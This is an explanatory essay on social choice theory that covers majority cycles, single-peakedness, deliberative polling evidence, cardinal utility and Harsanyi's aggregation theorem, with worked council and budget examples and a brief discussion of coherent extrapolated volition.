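*Two Concepts of Agreement* (List 2002) distinguishes substantive agreement from meta-level agreement. People agree substantively if they rank the options the same way, and at the meta-level if they share a view of what their disagreement is about. The five council members who each want a different tax rate have no substantive agreement, but they all see the question as one of higher or lower tax.

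*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) describes how a group might reach this second kind of agreement when choosing a source of electricity.

1. The members come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment.
2. They learn that coal is cheap but dirty, that natural gas is cleaner but costs more, and that wind is cleaner still and costs more again. This puts the options in the order coal, gas, wind.
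3. Each member picks a favourite according to how much the environment matters to them, and ranks the rest by distance from it. Someone who cares mostly about the environment would choose wind, then gas, then coal.

If most members complete all three steps, they are unlikely to produce a cycle, even if they still disagree about which source to build. List and colleagues add that the median member's favourite can then be an attractive compromise.

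In this example, facts about prices and emissions put gas in the middle, but no comparable facts determine the order of liberty, security and equality. If the members keep their different favourites but agree to see the dispute along one line, the choice of line decides who wins.

| Agreed line | Rankings that fit it | Majority's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Security – liberty – equality | Lena LSE or LES, Sam SLE, Ella ELS | liberty |
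| Liberty – security – equality | Lena LSE, Sam SEL or SLE, Ella ESL | security |
| Liberty – equality – security | Lena LES, Sam SEL, Ella ELS or ESL | equality |

Sam might say that the real question is how much the town should do for its residents, with liberty at one end, equality at the other and security in between. Ella might answer that it is how far the town should police people, which puts security at one end and makes sense of her original ranking. If she accepts Sam's question, she clarifies the debate but also gives Sam the result he wants.

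So agreement on the dimension is a less neutral requirement than it sounds. It is modest when the dimension is measurable, such as a tax rate, but when people are arguing about basic values, much of the dispute may be about which dimension matters.

The economist Jonathan Aldred has objected that many issues don't fit on one dimension. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, correctly replies that value restriction doesn't require one, but he grants that it is harder to see how discussion would lead people to meet such conditions without a shared dimension.

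### Why two dimensions are so much worse than one

Suppose the council members agree that their dispute has two dimensions, how much to change spending on policing and how much to change spending on housing. Lena wants no change to either, Sam wants to add $60,000 to policing only, and Ella wants to add $60,000 to housing only.

Each budget is a point on a map, with policing running across and housing running upwards. Lena's favourite is at the bottom left corner, Sam's is to the right of Lena's and Ella's is above Lena's, so the three form a triangle. Each member likes a budget less the further it lies from their favourite. The amounts and distances below are in thousands of dollars.

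| Budget | Policing | Housing | Distance from Lena | Distance from Sam | Distance from Ella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no change | +20 | 20 | 63 | 40 |
| B | +40 | no change | 40 | 20 | 72 |
| C | +20 | +40 | 45 | 57 | 28 |

Lena and Ella prefer A to B, Lena and Sam prefer B to C, and Sam and Ella prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form Condorcet's cycle again. This happens even though each member's preferences have a single peak on the map and all three agree about what is at stake.

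Choosing other budgets wouldn't help, because every budget on the map loses to some other budget. If a budget isn't on the straight line through Lena's and Sam's favourites, moving it to the nearest point on that line brings it closer to both favourites, so Lena and Sam will vote for the move. The same is true for the other two pairs of members. The three lines have no point in common, so every budget is off at least one of them, and two members will vote to change it. Even Lena's favourite loses, because Sam and Ella would both rather add $30,000 to each budget.

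If the three favourites lay on one straight line, the middle one would beat every other option. In 1967 Charles Plott worked out the corresponding condition for larger groups. In a group with an odd number of members, an option can be unbeaten only if it is one member's favourite and the other members form pairs who want to move it in exactly opposite directions. This sets aside special cases, such as several members sharing a favourite. Five members whose favourites are the four corners of a square and its centre meet the condition, so the centre is unbeaten. If one corner shifts slightly off the diagonal, a majority can agree on a small move away from the centre. Real groups are very unlikely to be so exactly balanced.

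Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that if each voter prefers options closer to their ideal, and every option loses to some other option in a majority vote, then some series of majority votes leads from any option to any other. Suppose the council starts by adding $20,000 to each budget and everyone votes sincerely.

| Vote | New proposal (thousands of dollars) | Who prefers it to the previous budget |
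|---|---|---|
| 1 | policing +39, housing +39 | Sam and Ella |
| 2 | policing +39, housing −38 | Lena and Sam |
| 3 | policing +97, housing +20 | Sam and Ella |
| 4 | policing −96, housing +20 | Lena and Ella |

After four votes, the council has cut policing by $96,000. All three members, even Lena, who wanted no increases, like the result much less than the budget they started with. Whoever set the agenda could have steered them to it.

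McKelvey's theorem shows that such a path exists, but not that a council will follow it. The members could refuse the first proposal if they foresaw where it would lead, or go back to the original budget, which would win unanimously. They could also vote on policing and housing separately. Each question then has one dimension, and the median member wants no change on either. The result is Lena's favourite, but Sam and Ella both prefer the $30,000 increases. Voting separately avoids the cycle by keeping that package off the agenda.

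The difference between one dimension and two matters for Black's theorem because economists use "single-peaked" in two ways. List points out that having a peak in a space of policies prevents majority cycles only if the space has one dimension. Black's condition requires every member's ranking to fit the same line. A group could meet it even in a two-dimensional dispute if it had only a few options and they happened to line up, but this becomes less likely the more freely people can combine policies.

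### How common are cycles?

If people rank three options at random, with no ties, the chance of a majority cycle rises from 1 in 18 (about 5.6%) for three people to about 8.8% for very large groups.

The larger figure comes from a short calculation. A voter with a random ranking puts A first a third of the time and last a third of the time, so A's comparisons with B and with C have the same result two-thirds of the time. The correlation between the two comparisons is therefore 1/3. In a large group, the vote margins follow a normal distribution with that same correlation, so the chance that A beats both B and C is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π, or about 30.4%. B and C each have the same chance of beating both of their rivals, so some option beats both of the others about 91.2% of the time, and there is a cycle the other 8.8% of the time.

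*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of options grows. The proof divides the options into separate sets of three, each with its own chance of a cycle. If three voters rank 30 options at random, there are ten such sets, so the chance of a cycle is at least 43%. With 300 options, it is over 99%. However, many of these cycles would be harmless, because they could occur among options that lose to something else anyway.

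List calls the predictions based on random rankings a "knife-edge" result. Suppose each voter has a 20% chance of holding LSE and a 16% chance of holding each of the other five rankings. The expected majorities for liberty over security, security over equality, and liberty over equality are each 52%. Such small majorities hardly matter in a group of ten people, but in a group of a million they make LSE almost certain to be the majority ranking.

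Some small departures do not have this effect. If the rankings LSE, SEL and ELS each have an 18% chance and the other three share the remaining 46% equally, a large group is almost certain to have a cycle. List accepts that such cases exist but considers them more contrived. That seems right for an electorate with a broad mix of opinion, but less obviously right for a society with three movements of similar size, each with a different main value and a different second choice.

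Evidence from real rankings mostly supports the optimists. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examines a large collection of such rankings, and 86% of the elections have a strong Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a pairwise vote. Another 8% have only a weak one, which loses to no other option but ties with at least one. In the remaining elections, about 6%, every option loses to some other, so there must be a cycle among the top options.

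Results vary widely around this average. Among rankings of cities, only 37% have a strong winner, 28% have just a weak one, and 35% have neither. The collection's "elections" also include results from Formula 1 and the Tour de France, where a cycle isn't evidence about anyone's values. An earlier study that the survey cites found no strong winner in 6.7% of the elections in one dataset, and in under 0.3% in each of its other datasets.

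Cycles therefore seem uncommon in the choices groups usually face, but not rare enough to ignore. These figures may also make groups look more coherent than they are, because someone has usually narrowed the options before anyone ranks them. Two or three candidates from established parties are easier to put in order than every possible way of weighing liberty, security and equality.

### Can discussion help?

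List considers it unrealistic to hope, as some once did, that proper discussion would make people unanimous and voting unnecessary. List notes that very few organisations decide purely by consensus, though the Quakers are often cited as an exception.

The political theorist David Miller suggested more modestly in 1992 that discussion could bring preferences closer to single-peaked by helping people see what they disagree about, and John Dryzek and List developed the idea in 2003. Even William Riker accepted that a shared view of the political dimension would guarantee a coherent result, but he expected discussion to produce that shared view only on "issues of minor importance".

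List and colleagues were the first to test the idea, using *deliberative polls*, in which researchers interview a random sample of the public, send the participants balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups with neutral moderators and question experts and policymakers who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the interview questions again.

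The data covered 13 issues from nine polls in the United States, Australia and Britain, with between 132 and 343 participants each. For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the most participants' rankings and recorded the share of participants it fitted. In the council's original profile this share is two-thirds, because every pair of members fits some line but no line fits all three, and after Ella's switch it rises to 1.

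Two-thirds is also the lowest possible share for three options if nobody ranks two of them equally. The minimum falls to one-third with four options and two-fifteenths with five, so a low score may partly reflect a long list of options.

The share rose by an average of ten percentage points across the 13 issues. List and colleagues also divided the issues by how much public attention they had received. For the ten issues with factual questions, they divided the participants by how many they could answer at the end.

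| Public attention | Average share before | Average share after | Change among the better informed | Change among the less informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (7 issues) | 0.49 | 0.63 | +0.21 | +0.13 |
| Moderate (3 issues) | 0.31 | 0.42 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| High (3 issues) | 0.75 | 0.74 | +0.08 | −0.11 |

The largest change came in New Haven, Connecticut, where participants discussed how far neighbouring towns should share their property-tax revenue. The four options had a fairly natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. The proportion of participants whose rankings fitted one line rose from 0.52 before the discussion to 0.80 after it, although their first choices became slightly more spread out, which the theory allows.

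This was typical, as agreement on first choices increased on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. List and colleagues conclude that as participants disagreed more, they also agreed more about what they disagreed about. The correlation behind this is only −0.31 across 13 cases, too weak to show that the two changes tend to occur together. But the figures do show that participants' rankings became more orderly even though their first choices did not, on average, become more alike.

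In Australia's poll on whether to become a republic, by contrast, the share of participants whose rankings fitted one line fell from 0.83 to 0.78, even though agreement on the answer grew. Before the weekend, 170 participants most wanted a directly elected president and 69 wanted one appointed by parliament. Afterwards, 67 wanted direct election and 209 wanted appointment. The line itself also changed, with the directly elected president in the middle at first and the appointed one there by the end. Many of the less informed participants may still have been ranking the options along the old line.

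The best evidence on whether discussion caused the change comes from New Haven, where half the participants discussed revenue sharing first and the other half discussed the local airport first. In both groups, most or all of the increase on revenue sharing came while they were discussing it. The comparison between better and less informed participants is weaker evidence that learning matters, since people who know more at the end of a weekend may also differ in other ways. But the comparison does count against the suspicion that everyone was merely copying the rankings of politicians they liked.

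Nine of the 13 issues concerned electricity in Texas, so the evidence comes from a narrow range of questions. The three prominent issues had only three options each, which guarantees a high score, so their results are less reassuring than they look. On a scale from 0 (the minimum possible score) to 1 (a perfect fit), the prominent issues started at about 0.27 and the obscure ones at about 0.23. This small difference gives little support to List and colleagues' explanation for expecting discussion to have little effect on the prominent issues, which was that years of public debate had already structured people's preferences.

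All 13 groups already had a Condorcet winner before discussion began, though discussion changed the winner on eight issues. The polls are good evidence that discussion can make preferences more orderly, and that more order makes cycles less likely. But they don't show that discussion can bring coherence to a group like Lena, Sam and Ella, who begin with a cycle and disagree about basic values.

### Why discussion offers no guarantee

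Discussion faces an impossibility theorem of its own. In 2011 List treated it as a function that takes everyone's rankings beforehand and returns everyone's rankings afterwards. He asked for five properties:

- It works for every possible profile.
- Everyone still has a coherent ranking at the end.
- If everyone agrees at the start, they still agree at the end.
- People don't always ignore their own initial preferences.
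- People's final preferences between two options depend only on what the group initially thought of those two.

With three or more options, only one function has all five properties, and it is the one in which nobody ever changes their mind.

The last requirement is the obvious one to drop. Ella might reasonably change her mind about liberty and security after hearing why Sam is so worried about equality. But if views on one option can influence views on another, members may gain by misreporting theirs. So the theorem allows much useful discussion, as long as people are reasonably honest.

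How open people are to persuasion also matters. In a model by Juan Perote-Peña and Ashley Piggins, there is a true ranking of the options, and people can persuade only those whose preferences are close enough to their own. If people listen only to those whose preferences nearly match theirs, discussion can't reliably lead the group to the truth. If they listen more widely, it can, but only with a suitable voting rule and a carefully designed order of conversations. The political theorist David van Mill worries that very open discussion may leave the cycles in place, while discussion controlled tightly enough to remove them may no longer be free and equal.

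A language model can do some of the mediating. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment with a system called the "Habermas machine". Participants wrote their opinions on a political question, and the system drafted statements meant to express what the group had in common, then revised them in response to criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together afterwards.

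This is evidence for some convergence on particular questions, more than the deliberative polls usually found. But a statement everyone can accept may not rank anything. Lena, Sam and Ella could all endorse "the budget should protect liberty, security and equality" and still end up in their cycle when they vote on which should come first.

### When the like-minded talk to each other

Discussion can also drive people apart. In 2002, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described *group polarisation*, in which members of a group tend to move further in the direction they already favoured after talking among themselves. Groups that start out mildly conservative or mildly progressive may become strongly so.

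According to List, researchers have observed polarisation especially in groups whose members start out with similar views. Deliberative polls mix people at random, give them balanced materials and use moderators, which makes an echo chamber less likely. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä found in 2015 that even like-minded groups may avoid polarisation under good conditions. *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical* (2025), an interview with James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed deliberative polling, presents deliberation as a way to reduce polarisation. By deliberation it means people meeting as moral equals, weighing evidence and remaining willing to change their minds, a description that much political conversation doesn't meet.

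Polarisation needn't make a group incoherent. Suppose that of 101 people, 50 hold LSE, 50 hold ESL and one holds SEL. This profile is single-peaked, so majority voting gives a coherent ranking. Security beats both liberty and equality by 51 to 50, although only one person ranks it first. If that person switched to LSE, liberty would win instead. Both group rankings are coherent, but one person's vote decides between two very different results.

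Coherence is in greater danger when people sort themselves into separate groups. Suppose a town has three equally large communities that never talk to one another. After long discussion, everyone in the first comes to hold LSE, everyone in the second SEL and everyone in the third ELS. Each community agrees completely, but the town as a whole has a cycle, because two-thirds majorities prefer L to S, S to E and E to L.

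## Does counting the strength of preferences make coherence possible?

Majority voting ignores how much each of the town's three communities cares about its ranking. So we might ask people how strongly they prefer one option to another, and add up the answers. The totals can't produce a cycle, for the same reason that Borda scores can't.

Suppose Lena, Sam and Ella keep their original rankings but put numbers on the three priorities.

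| | Liberty | Security | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Sam | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Ella | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 12 | 18 | 14 |

Pairwise majority voting would still give a cycle, but the totals put security first, equality second and liberty third.

Numbers like these are *cardinal utilities*, which show how strong a person's preferences are relative to one another. Sam's preference for security over equality (8 points) is twice as strong as his preference for equality over liberty (4 points). But the unit and the zero point are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale. If we double all of Ella's numbers, they still describe the same preferences, but the totals become 18 for liberty, 20 for security and 21 for equality, so equality wins.

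Choosing between Ella's original numbers and the doubled ones requires an *interpersonal comparison*, a statement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. On the original numbers, Sam gains more from having security rather than equality (8) than Ella loses (5). On the doubled numbers, Ella loses 10, which is more than Sam gains.

### Why strength alone isn't enough

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that cardinal utilities without interpersonal comparisons don't escape Arrow's theorem. He replaced each member's ranking with a number for each option, and required the group's ranking to stay the same if anyone's numbers were all multiplied by the same positive constant or all shifted by the same amount. With three or more options, still no rule meets Arrow's conditions.

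The strength of a preference between two options has meaning only in comparison with a third. Lena's 2-point preference for liberty over security matters only relative to her 1-point preference for security over equality. Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the group to rank two options using only what people think of those two, so the group can't consider equality when it ranks liberty and security. That leaves two numbers for each member, and if they differ, rescaling can turn the higher into 1 and the lower into 0. The group can therefore use only the order of the two numbers, which is a ranking, so Arrow's proof still applies.

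### What comparisons between people allow

Once the group can compare its members' well-being, some rules meet all of Arrow's conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any one of three kinds of comparison is enough. The table applies one rule for each kind to the council's original numbers, now treated as measures of how well off each member would be.

| Rule | Comparison it needs | Council's ranking |
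|---|---|---|
| Add up everyone's numbers | Does Sam gain more than Ella loses? | security (18), equality (14), liberty (12) |
| *Maximin*: judge each option by its worst-off person | Is Sam under liberty worse off than Lena under equality? | equality (3), security (2), liberty (0) |
| Head-count: have as few people as possible below a fixed line, here 5 | Is this person above or below the line? | liberty (1 person), then security and equality (2 each) |

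The first rule is the classical utilitarian one. The second is a version of the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a society should do as well as it can by its worst-off members. The third resembles a common way of measuring poverty and needs a way to break ties. All three give the council a coherent ranking, but each reflects a different priority.

In 1978, Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers narrowed the choice to two kinds of rule. They assumed that the group can compare both levels of welfare and gains. Their other conditions included that the rule ignore people who are indifferent between all the options, and that someone who will be best off anyway not always get their way. One kind of rule adds up welfare, though it may treat ties differently. The other is *leximin*, which works like maximin but breaks ties by looking at the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. The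 council would still have to choose between them, and so between security and equality.

All this assumes that comparing the strength of different people's preferences means something, which Lionel Robbins and Arrow denied. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends such comparisons on commonsense, conceptual and practical grounds. To help make them, Ng uses an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If each of these increases counts as one unit, we can in principle compare people by counting units. But then someone who notices finer differences has more units, and it isn't obvious that they should have more influence.

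Comparing people's welfare is easier if welfare consists of something others can observe, such as income or what a person is able to do. It is also easier if we measure how far people get what they want, but that can be unfair. A person content with cheap food would count as no better off than someone who is satisfied only with caviar and gets it.

The council has a further difficulty because its members disagree about what the town should value, as well as about who gains and who loses. If we found out that Ella would be miserable under a budget that puts liberty first, we would have a good reason to take her feelings into account, but that wouldn't show how good her case for equality is.

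### Grades instead of numbers

Voters can also give more information than a ranking without claiming to measure anything precisely. They can grade the options, for instance as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible. The group then ranks the options by their median grades.

| | Liberty | Security | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | excellent | good | poor |
| Sam | poor | excellent | acceptable |
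| Ella | acceptable | poor | excellent |
| Median | acceptable | good | acceptable |

Security comes first and the other two tie. With an odd number of voters, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. It satisfies independence because the median grade for security depends only on the grades people give to security. Arrow came to recognise this possibility. In a 2012 interview that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he described voters who call each option good or bad, and said this way of voting was "not included in my theorem".

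Grading works only if the words mean the same to everyone. Suppose Lena grades more harshly, calling security "poor" and equality "terrible", though her feelings haven't changed. The median grade for security falls to "poor", and security drops from first place to last. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people may have very different standards for awarding grades, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. A shared grading language is therefore also a kind of interpersonal comparison, though ordinary words make it look easier than it is.

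Grades reduce the temptation to exaggerate. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who have proposed a refined version of median grading, point out that a voter who grades an option above its median cannot raise the median by changing that grade, only lower it. So people who only want each option's final grade to be close to their own have no reason to lie. But if the grades decide which option wins, voters are tempted to exaggerate again.

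### Harsanyi's theorem

So far, adding up utilities is just one coherent rule among several. The economist John Harsanyi argued for it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) by considering choices between *lotteries*, meaning outcomes with known probabilities.

Lotteries can measure how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. Suppose Lena is indifferent between having security for certain and having a one-third chance of liberty and a two-thirds chance of equality. If liberty is 1 on her scale and equality is 0, security is 1/3, which fits the 6, 4 and 3 she gave before. Economists call these numbers *von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities*. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

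Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

1. Each member ranks lotteries by expected utility.
2. So does the group, on a scale of its own.
3. If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If some member also strictly prefers it, so does the group.

It follows that the group's utility for any outcome x is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x), where every weight is positive.

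*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses an example about fruit to explain why the premises force this. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. The numbers here are added for illustration. On scales where a banana is 1 and a coconut is 0, an apple is worth 0.6 to Ann and a strawberry 0.5 to Bob. On the group's scale, a banana each is 1 and a coconut each is 0. How good is it for the group if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry?

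1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry.
2. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so each is indifferent between them. By the third premise, so is the group.
3. A coconut each is worth 0, and all the outcomes have a probability of one half. So the value of "apple and strawberry" must equal the value of "apple and coconut" plus the value of "coconut and strawberry".
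4. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the group has to follow Ann's preferences. She finds an apple exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of a banana, so "apple and coconut" is worth 0.6 × w, where w is the group's value for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut.
5. In the same way, "coconut and strawberry" is worth 0.5 × v, where v is the group's value for giving Ann a coconut and Bob a banana.
6. So "apple and strawberry" is worth 0.6w + 0.5v.

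The theorem doesn't determine w and v. If the group thinks it equally good for either person to have the banana, both weights are 0.5 and the answer is 0.55. If it favours Ann, with a weight of 0.9 for her and 0.1 for Bob, the answer is 0.59. In both cases, the group satisfies all three premises.

The theorem proves that any group that is coherent about risk and respects unanimity must, in effect, add up its members' utilities with some set of weights. It does not prove that groups are coherent, because the second premise assumes that the group ranks lotteries by expected utility, which already requires a complete and transitive ranking. The converse is also true, since any set of positive weights gives a group ranking that meets the premises. So this demanding kind of coherence is possible for any group whose members rank lotteries by expected utility.

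Harsanyi's result doesn't contradict Arrow's, because its premises concern a single profile of preferences and allow the weights to change when people's preferences change. A group that wants one rule for all profiles has to say how it will set the weights for each one.

### Setting the weights

An apparently fair solution is to score everyone's options on a scale from 0 for their least favourite to 1 for their favourite. Suppose persons 1 and 2 both value options A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and person 3 values them at 0, 10 and 5.

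| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, rescaled | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Person 2, rescaled | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Person 3, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total with all three options | 2 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Total with only A and B | 2 | 1 | – |

If only A and B are available, persons 1 and 2 each give A 1 and B 0, and person 3 does the opposite, so A wins by 2 to 1. If C is also available, B beats A by 2.8 to 2. Nobody has changed their mind about A or B, and C comes a distant last. C changes the result only by stretching the scales of persons 1 and 2, which makes their preference for A over B look small.

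That may well be the right conclusion about persons 1 and 2, who seem to care little about the difference between A and B. But it makes the result depend on which options are listed. Person 3 can get B instead of A just by nominating C, much as Lena could get liberty by controlling the order of votes.

The group could prevent this by permanently fixing the scales, using the best and worst options anyone can imagine. Then nobody could change the result by adding or removing a feasible option. But opinions about options that nobody will choose would still affect the result. If persons 1 and 2 came to value C at 9, the same as B, instead of 0, then B's total would fall to 1 and A would win again.

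Harsanyi also suggested finding the weights by asking what an observer would prefer if they had an equal chance of turning out to be any member of the group. The observer would give everyone's utility equal weight, but would first have to put Ann's life and Bob's life on one scale, so the problem of comparing people remains. The philosopher John Broome thinks instead that ethical judgements come first and help to fix the scale. For Broome, saying that one person's benefit counts for more than another's means that it would be better to bring about the first benefit. The philosopher Jake Nebel, who quotes Broome's view, prefers to think that there is some independent way of comparing people. If Broome is right, Lena, Sam and Ella can't use the weights to settle an ethical disagreement, because they would need to agree on some ethics to set the weights.

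### An impossibility theorem for cardinal preferences

Paul Samuelson conjectured that Arrow's result would hold even if people and groups expressed their preferences as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved that the conjecture holds for continuous aggregation rules but fails if discontinuous rules are allowed. Under a continuous rule, a tiny change in the members' preferences never makes the group's preferences jump.

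An anonymous writer on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, used this theorem to criticise *coherent extrapolated volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) argues that measuring the strength of preferences wouldn't exempt the proposal from Arrow's impossibility result. Expected utility theory contains a continuity axiom, so an AI that used it to model people would face the impossibility too. The writer thought the only way to avoid this was to model human preferences without that axiom.

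This confuses two continuity conditions. The continuity axiom in expected utility theory is about how one person ranks lotteries, while the theorem's condition is about how the group's preferences change as its members' preferences change. Changing the model of each person wouldn't remove the theorem's condition.

In a comment on the post, Qiaochu Yuan explained that Schmeidler and Kalai treat two sets of numbers as the same if they differ only by rescaling. To add people's utilities in that framework, one must first choose a standard scale, and the scale changes when an option is removed. Addition therefore fails the theorem's independence condition, for the same reason that removing C changed the winner from B to A. If people's utilities are already comparable, no rescaling is needed and the theorem doesn't apply. The post's author accepted this correction.

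But Yuan also noted that comparable utilities bring a different danger, the *utility monster*, someone whose utilities are so large that everyone else's hardly count. Another commenter, Gwern, added that people would have a strong incentive to become one, just as they have an incentive to stuff ballot boxes.

Yudkowsky doubted that independence is morally required. He imagined an auction in which everybody has the same amount of money, which rules out utility monsters, and can spend it to prevent outcomes as well as to bring them about. If an outcome disappears from the list, anyone who was paying to prevent it can spend that money on other things. The result could then reasonably change, even though nobody was going to choose the outcome that disappeared.

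The exchange shows that the theorem doesn't refute extrapolated volition, but the scaling problem remains. Someone who knew exactly what each person would want after long reflection would still have to decide how to weigh one person's wishes against another's, and equal budgets are one of several ethical answers.

### Is the weighted sum fair?

Harsanyi thought he had provided a foundation for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility may not measure well-being.

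Suppose we can measure well-being directly, and a cautious person is indifferent between a level of 25 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100. This person's utility for 25 is halfway between the utilities for 0 and 100, although 25 is only a quarter of the way up in well-being. If two people like this get equal weights, Harsanyi's sum of utilities is the same when both are at 25 as when one is at 100 and the other at 0. A utilitarian would prefer the second case, because total well-being is 100 rather than 50. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report Sen's verdict that Harsanyi's theorem is "primarily a representation theorem", meaning it shows that the group's ranking can be written as a sum of utilities, not that the group should add up well-being.

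Harsanyi replied that if we always choose whatever maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, we gain nothing by refusing to call those utilities their welfare. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives a more careful defence in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. We can easily say that one life is better for a person than another, but Greaves argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" were not precise enough to settle what it means for one improvement to be exactly twice as large as another. On this view, Harsanyi suggested a way to make such words precise, so he didn't confuse utility with a quantity that everybody already understood. Greaves does accept the separate criticism that the theorem supports only a *weighted* sum.

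The group's ranking is complete and transitive whatever the numbers measure, so who is right makes little difference to whether the group's values can be coherent. The dispute matters more for deciding whether the group should act on the ranking.

Other critics reject the premises. Greaves notes that someone who values equality in itself has a reason to doubt the third premise. The first two steps of the fruit example show why. Ann and Bob each have the same chances in both coin tosses. In the first toss they do well or badly together, but the second always leaves one of them with a coconut and the other with something better. Someone who cares about equality may prefer the first toss even though neither Ann nor Bob does.

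The second premise also faces an objection about fairness. Suppose the town has one dose of a medicine that Sam and Ella need equally. With equal weights, the expected total is the same whether the group gives the dose to Sam, gives it to Ella or tosses a coin. The group must therefore be indifferent among the three options, yet the coin toss seems fairer. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (1994), the economist Philippe Mongin traces this criticism to Peter Diamond in 1967. Harsanyi replied in a 1975 paper subtitled "Do Welfare Economists Have a Special Exemption from Bayesian Rationality?"

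Preferring the toss creates a problem. If it is better than simply giving Sam the medicine, and the coin comes up for Sam, the group seems to have a reason to toss again, and so on forever. The natural solution is to treat Sam's getting the medicine after a fair toss as a different outcome from his getting it through favouritism. The group can then value fairness and still rank lotteries by expected utility. But if Sam and Ella don't care how the decision is made, the group can't care either under the third premise. The weighted sum can therefore include fairness only as far as the members value it.

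### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's lotteries have known probabilities, but in most real decisions people disagree about what is likely as well as what is good. This disagreement causes a new conflict between coherence and unanimity.

Two men are considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, and each is 90% sure he will win. Each expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 from fighting, so both want to fight. If the group must respect unanimous preferences, it has to approve the duel.

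But a group that ranks lotteries by expected utility needs a single probability. Let p be the chance that the first man wins. His expected value is 6p − 5 and the second man's is 1 − 6p. These add up to −4 whatever p is, so a group that weighs the two men equally must reject the duel.

Mongin proved in 1995 that the conflict is general. If the members differ enough in both their values and their beliefs, the group can't satisfy expected utility theory and also respect every unanimous preference, unless it copies one member. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler replied in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004) that the unanimity condition is at fault. They used the example of a duel to argue that a group needn't endorse a unanimous choice that rests on contradictory beliefs. If the group has to respect unanimity only when everyone has the same beliefs about the events that matter to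 the choice, coherence is possible. The group's utilities are then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, explain the asymmetry between values and beliefs. Trade that results from different tastes is usually good, because tastes can't be wrong, but when it results from incompatible beliefs, somebody may have made a mistake. They propose that unanimity should count only if some belief that all the members could share would make the choice good for each of them. The duel fails this test because the first man should fight only if his chance of winning is more than 5/6, and the second only if the first man's chance is less than 1/6.

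This argument is convincing about duels, but it is less clear that people can't be wrong about values. If Ella's ranking rests on a mistake about what equality would do for the town, it is flawed in the same way as the duellists' confidence.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that even unanimity based on identical beliefs can mislead. Suppose Ann and Bob know that one of three pipes is leaking. A repair would benefit each of them by 3 if the leak is in pipe 1 or 2, and harm each of them by 2 if it is in pipe 3. Ann has ruled out pipe 1 and Bob has ruled out pipe 2, but they haven't told each other. Each therefore gives pipe 3 a 50% chance and expects to gain 0.5 from the repair. Because they both favour the repair and agree on the only probability that matters to it, the restricted condition requires the group to approve. But if they pooled what they know, they would realise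 that the leak is in pipe 3 and reject the repair.

A planner who knew which possibilities each person had ruled out could work this out without asking any more questions. So before a group combines its members' probabilities, it should find out what evidence they are based on.

More recently, researchers have tried to settle the weights or to relax the demand for a single probability. In 2021 Brandl obtained a result like that of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, except that the group first rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling settles the weights but also makes the choice between A and B depend on what people think of a third option, C.

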